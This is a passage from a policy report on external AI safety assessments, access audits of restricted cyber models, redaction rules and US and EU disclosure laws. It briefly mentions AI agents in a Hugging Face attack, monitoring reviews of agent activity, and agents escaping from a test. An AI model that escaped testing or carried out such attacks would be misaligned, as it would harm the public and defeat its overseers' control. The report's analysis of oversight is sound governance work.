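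OpenAI's principles call for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and there are several. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, and Balesni was one of its founding members. Few organisations have the skills for this work, so banning all such ties would probably leave nobody to do it, but each tie should be listed on an audit card.

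Critics say the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

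OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Its head of assurance, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo defends the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot falls short of that standard, but Apollo has kept the right to say so in its reports. That right is valuable, since METR and Redwood did not have it in the monitoring review.

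### Terms for an audit of access

The four assessments cover alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, and the safeguards that catch it when it doesn't. They don't cover who can use OpenAI's restricted models, so all four assessors could finish their work without learning how many organisations have GPT-6 Cyber or whether any of them should have been refused access.

Some of the terms would suit an audit of access with little change. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood used computers that belonged to OpenAI and never left its offices, which would also be a sensible precaution when an auditor reads a list of customers. Giving the company time to fix a problem before publication matters even more when the problem is a login that an intruder could use that day. Apollo's attestation rule would also work, because staff will tell an auditor things she can't confirm.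 However, she shouldn't accept an attestation for anything she could count herself.

The limits on scope are less suitable. A developer and an auditor can agree on the questions in advance, but the auditor should choose the dates. The auditor should also be free to follow an account wherever it leads, even to a contractor, which the Mythos Preview case would have required.

Restricting the auditor to a list of approved interviewees would be especially damaging, because a developer is unlikely to put forward a reviewer who approves existing customers with little scrutiny in a busy week. The auditor should choose interviewees from everyone who handles applications, alerts and withdrawals, including some at random, and the developer shouldn't attend the interviews.

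Intellectual property is also a weaker reason for secrecy in access audits than in alignment assessments. An alignment assessor may see how a company trains its models, which would be valuable to a rival. An access auditor reads admission files, account lists and contracts, which contain few technical secrets apart from the design of the misuse detectors. Most of what she must protect is information about the partners, such as their names and weaknesses. There is therefore little need to ban her firm from working for a second developer, provided it uses separate teams.

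### A rule for redactions

In the example of the 100 developers, a note that something was missing preserved the value of the remaining reports. But readers can't tell from such a note alone whether the developer removed a customer's name or the only evidence of a break-in. For each redaction, the auditor should publish her conclusion, the kind of material removed, the reason, and the effect on confidence.

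When a developer removes material from an audit report, the auditor's conclusion has to stay, or the developer could remove any bad finding. The report should also say what kind of material was removed, so readers know whether they are missing a detail or the proof. It should give the reason for the removal so that readers can object, for instance if the developer cited intellectual property to remove a count of unapproved accounts. The auditor should be the one to state how the removal affects confidence in the conclusion, since the developer has an interest in calling every removal minor.

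A statement that evidence is missing from an audit report has to say whether the developer removed it from the report or withheld it from the auditor, because "confidential material omitted" could describe either. Removing evidence from the report doesn't change the auditor's confidence, since she has already seen it, but it prevents her readers from checking it. If the developer withheld the evidence from her, her own confidence should also fall.

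The summer's reports provide some real cases on which to test the rule.

| Redaction | Conclusion | Kind of material | Reason | Effect on confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's grounds for lowering an estimate of lost data | Published | Stated | Intellectual property | Readers can work it out |
| How OpenAI trained and used the main model in the attack | Published | Stated | Intellectual property | Not stated |
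| Anything OpenAI removed from the summary of the monitoring review | Published in outline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

METR's estimate shows that a redaction can do little harm. METR first calculated that 7.5% of the agents' activity was missing because their software environments had reset, then decided this was too high and published a figure of 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction. But METR also published the 7.5% figure, so a sceptic can use that and see that most of the activity survives. The tracing of 93 out of 100 messages also supports METR's view, and it doesn't depend on the redacted reasoning.

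The second case is less satisfactory. The general assurance on METR's first page covers only unmarked redactions, and METR marked this one. Readers know that OpenAI removed some context about the model's training and use, but not whether that context would change their view of why the agents behaved as they did. METR could have told them in one more sentence. The monitoring review fails the test because its terms did not allow the evaluators to pass. Apollo's terms should allow it to pass if it uses them fully.

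In an audit of access, an entry under the rule might read: "Three of the 51 partners we inspected had left former employees' logins open. We have removed their names because intruders could target them. We visited all three, and the removal does not affect our conclusion." Readers lose almost nothing by not seeing the names. Another entry might read: "Forty accounts matched no approval. The developer told us they belong to a government customer but did not show us the records. We therefore cannot conclude that every account was approved." That entry withholds more, and readers can tell from it that they should not rely on the developer's claim that nobody else can get in.

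The auditor could guard against later tampering by publishing a hash of the full report, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws. A regulator who received the full text could then confirm that it was the version the auditor signed.

The rule needs adjusting for a small programme, where readers can identify a partner from the kind of material alone. In that case, the auditor should describe the material in broader terms.

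A fault that intruders could still use is harder to handle, because even a carefully redacted entry would tell them that a way in exists. The auditor should withhold the whole entry while the developer repairs the fault, but only up to a deadline fixed before the audit began, perhaps 30 days for a faulty permission. Once the fault was repaired, she would publish the finding with the dates of its discovery and repair. If it was still open at the deadline, she could report that the developer had failed to repair a serious access fault in time, without saying where it was.

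## What laws and voluntary commitments require developers to disclose

A developer can refuse to sign the contract that gives an auditor the right to publish, but it cannot opt out of a disclosure law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed disclosure laws for the most powerful AI models, and these generally cover access for selected partners. But the laws mostly concern how a developer manages very large risks, and none requires it to publish its partners' names.

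| Law | Does access for selected partners count as release? | What the developer must disclose about access, security and partners | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes, unless the partner mainly develops or evaluates the model | General restrictions on use; its safeguards against catastrophic risks; how it protects unreleased weights | The public; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it explains the redaction |
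| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | The same subjects "in detail" | The public; incident reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois: SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | As in California, with a further exception for research on the model | The same subjects as California, plus a yearly audit report | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | As in California, but not from the auditor |
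| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer supplies the model commercially for use in the EU | Safeguards and security measures for the model and its versions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary | From the summary only: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

### When partner access counts as deployment

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to even one third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April. If the model exceeded the computing threshold, as is very likely, this counted as deployment, and Anthropic owed the public a transparency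 report by then. A system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information.

Access does not count as deployment if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that searches its own software with Mythos is using the model, so Anthropic cannot rely on the exception for that access. The exception probably covers a contractor that helps build or test the model, like the one whose employee was reportedly involved in the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

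The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also exempts access for "researching" the model. That could tempt a developer to call an early release a research preview, as AWS did with Mythos Preview. The label alone should not be enough, because the exemption covers research on the model, not research that merely uses it, such as a biologist using Mythos to study proteins.

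In all three states, a developer must publish a new report only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and it explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Further training like that used to produce GPT-5.4-Cyber might count as a substantial modification. Changing the safeguards without changing the weights might not, although Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 showed how much such a change can matter. A developer may therefore be able to give some customers far more hacking ability without publishing anything new.

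### What the state laws leave out

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, outside assessment of those safeguards, how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and how it responds to serious incidents. The developer must also publish a transparency report for each model that gives its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use.

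Anthropic could satisfy that last item with one sentence telling Mythos customers to test only systems they own or have permission to test. It would not have to say how many customers there are, how it chose them, how many applicants it refused or which cloud companies host the model. New York's wording is a little stricter, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in the framework, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

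The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. In all three states, the term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help to a human attacker counts if it is for a biological or chemical weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

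Suppose a criminal uses a stolen Mythos login to attack a hospital network, choosing the targets and approving each step. The attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, because a human supervised it. An attack by agents that had escaped from a test could fall within it. Restricted-access cyber programmes exist largely to stop people like this criminal, so a developer could comply with all three laws and leave customer vetting out of its framework. OpenAI rates its models' cyber risk under its own framework anyway, but these definitions do not clearly require it to plan for a human attacker.

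### Access failures that developers need not report

The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents", and an access failure rarely qualifies as one. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if someone copied all of Mythos's weights, Anthropic would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April was even further from meeting the definition, because the outsiders reportedly used the model without taking its weights.

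Goyal and colleagues say the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California either. They attribute this to the narrow definition, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and on some model behaviour outside an evaluation.

A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets only yearly summaries with identifying details removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

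Staff can report some things that the company does not have to disclose. California protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It does not include outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients. The protection also covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude someone who approves customers' applications. An analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments removed contractors from the protections. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

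### Redaction and trade secrets

Developers resist giving auditors access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that even with ordinary access, outsiders can work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation on its answers. This is a serious objection to opening up a model but a weak one to publishing an admission policy, because the rules on who may use Mythos would not help anyone copy it.

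The state laws address the objection in two ways. Developers give some information, such as summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, only to officials. They may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as they can without revealing what they removed, and keep the full text for five years.

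That amounts to half of the rule proposed earlier for audit reports. Suppose a developer writes in its transparency report, "We have removed one of our test results because it would help attackers." The reader learns what kind of material was removed and why. But the law does not require the developer to keep the conclusion in the report or to explain how the removal affects confidence in it, so the reader cannot tell whether the missing result was reassuring.

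Officials also don't automatically see the full text. SB 53 requires the developer to keep it but creates no routine procedure for handing it over. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's law would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division the unredacted safety protocol on request. The final law does not give them that right. Another law firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed them in March 2026.

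Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Amendments changed the assessments of internal use from public disclosures to confidential filings and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents.

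SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred the developer from disclosing the restrictions on a model, it would probably override the law, and the public might have no way to learn that the contract existed.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

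The law protects trade secrets by controlling how the auditor works. She can see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents that the developer published with redactions, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials receive the redacted copy too, so the auditor will know more than the regulator.

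The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. How useful that is for judging access depends on what the developer put in its framework. Suppose the auditor samples 60 customers of a restricted model and finds three whose identity nobody checked. If the framework promises an identity check for every customer, she has found a breach. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", the same three cases may not show a breach. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vague promises.

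But two provisions in that section could make the audit more valuable. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, so the auditor can compare public claims with internal files. The other allows only necessary redactions, and she will have both the redacted and unredacted versions. In California and New York, no independent person routinely makes such comparisons.

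In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. These laws could make it easier to find a credible auditor, but a register does not oblige developers to hire anyone on it. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presented it in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling".

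### What the EU's AI Office receives

Under the EU AI Act, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so OpenAI's work with ENISA and other European agencies would very probably count as placing a model on the market.

A developer would also find it hard to treat the restricted version as a separate model. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so selling one to the public would subject the other to the same duties.

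The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", maintain the models' cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, both essentially unredacted. The model report covers the safeguards, the security measures and the differences between the versions offered.

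On restricted access, the Code is considerably stronger than the American laws. Its systemic risks include cyber offence, which METR's draft describes as covering models that make it much easier for malicious people to mount attacks. The rules therefore cover the case of the criminal who directs Mythos against a hospital. The Code also lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, so a developer that relies on vetting to keep a model safe should explain to the AI Office how the vetting works and what its limits are. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, with a first report due within five days.

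The public gets much less detail than the AI Office. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of their framework and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU officials must also protect trade secrets in what they receive. The public may therefore learn that Anthropic vets Mythos users without learning the vetting process, which is disclosed to the AI Office.

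The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and that month it requested information about developers' security practices. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Neither the Act nor the Code requires developers to send a list of partners without being asked, so the AI Office would probably have to request one.

### Pending bills and voluntary commitments

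The United States has no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is one of several bills pending in Congress, and Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would require audits of leading developers. A federal law could reduce the information states receive, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states can already accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would also require equivalent audits.

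The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's report of the signing. It is voluntary, so a company that showed its auditor nothing about its partners would break no law.

The companies' own policies include OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic publishes risk reports. Under a voluntary policy, the company decides whether a release to partners requires a report, what the report covers, who reads it and what to redact, and it can change these decisions later.

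State law can make some of these promises binding. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. One example in METR's draft would require a developer whose model can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself to verify customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR offers this as sample wording and doesn't claim that it would be sufficient. But if OpenAI put that wording in its statutory framework and then skipped the check, California could sue.

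It is less clear whether the same promise would bind a company if it appeared in a separate policy. Anthropic, for instance, published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general might argue that both documents meet the law's broad definition of a framework, but Anthropic could reply that only the first was written to comply with the law. The case for treating a promise as binding is even weaker if it appears only in a blog post or on a help page.

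Where a company publishes the promise also affects whether it has to explain changes to it. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI gave no such notice when it changed the rules for Trusted Access accounts on its help page. A company that moved its main access rules into the framework would have to explain any material change to them.

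### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. News reports of the complaint describe grounds other than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal or fraudulent business practices, and seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

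California's suit against OpenAI concerns what the company told the public, but none of these reports mentions a claim that it broke SB 53's disclosure duties. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI answered that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

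A ban on misleading statements has limited value for assessing access because it applies only to what a company chooses to say. OpenAI could be liable if it falsely claimed to check every Daybreak customer each year, but if it said nothing about yearly checks, there would be no statement to challenge. A suit like Bonta's could persuade a cautious company to publish less. A duty to disclose specific facts, such as the number of customers rechecked in the past year, would prevent companies from staying silent about them.

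The dispute also shows how hard it can be for a regulator to get documents. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays CyberScoop, the complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this account from one side is accurate, a regulator with a right to investigate may get much less than one with a right to receive a specified document by a specified date.

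### Whether a regulator can review the choice of partners

No current law lets a regulator approve or reject a developer's choice of partners in advance. Neither the three state laws nor the EU's rules require a developer to submit a list of partners and wait for an answer. Executive Order 14409 provides for officials to help select early users, but the developer takes part voluntarily.

The claim is too strong if "review" means examining the choice afterwards. The AI Office can demand information about a model's safeguards, and if these include vetting, it has good grounds to ask who passed and why. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability in the EU. State officials in the US have narrower powers. California's attorney general could subpoena admission files if he suspected that a developer had broken a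 promise in its framework or misled the public about its vetting. He could then challenge the broken promise, but not a poor choice of partner that the developer's own rules allowed.

The federal government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. These controls can stop access altogether, but they set no published standard for choosing among partners.

New York could go further without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the office that enforces it consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could use that power to require the six-monthly admission figures suggested earlier and to receive the list of partners in confidence. A developer might object that the Act concerns catastrophic risk, not ordinary customer vetting. That objection would be somewhat persuasive for a model restricted only because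 human hackers might misuse it, but much less so for one that could also help someone make a biological weapon.
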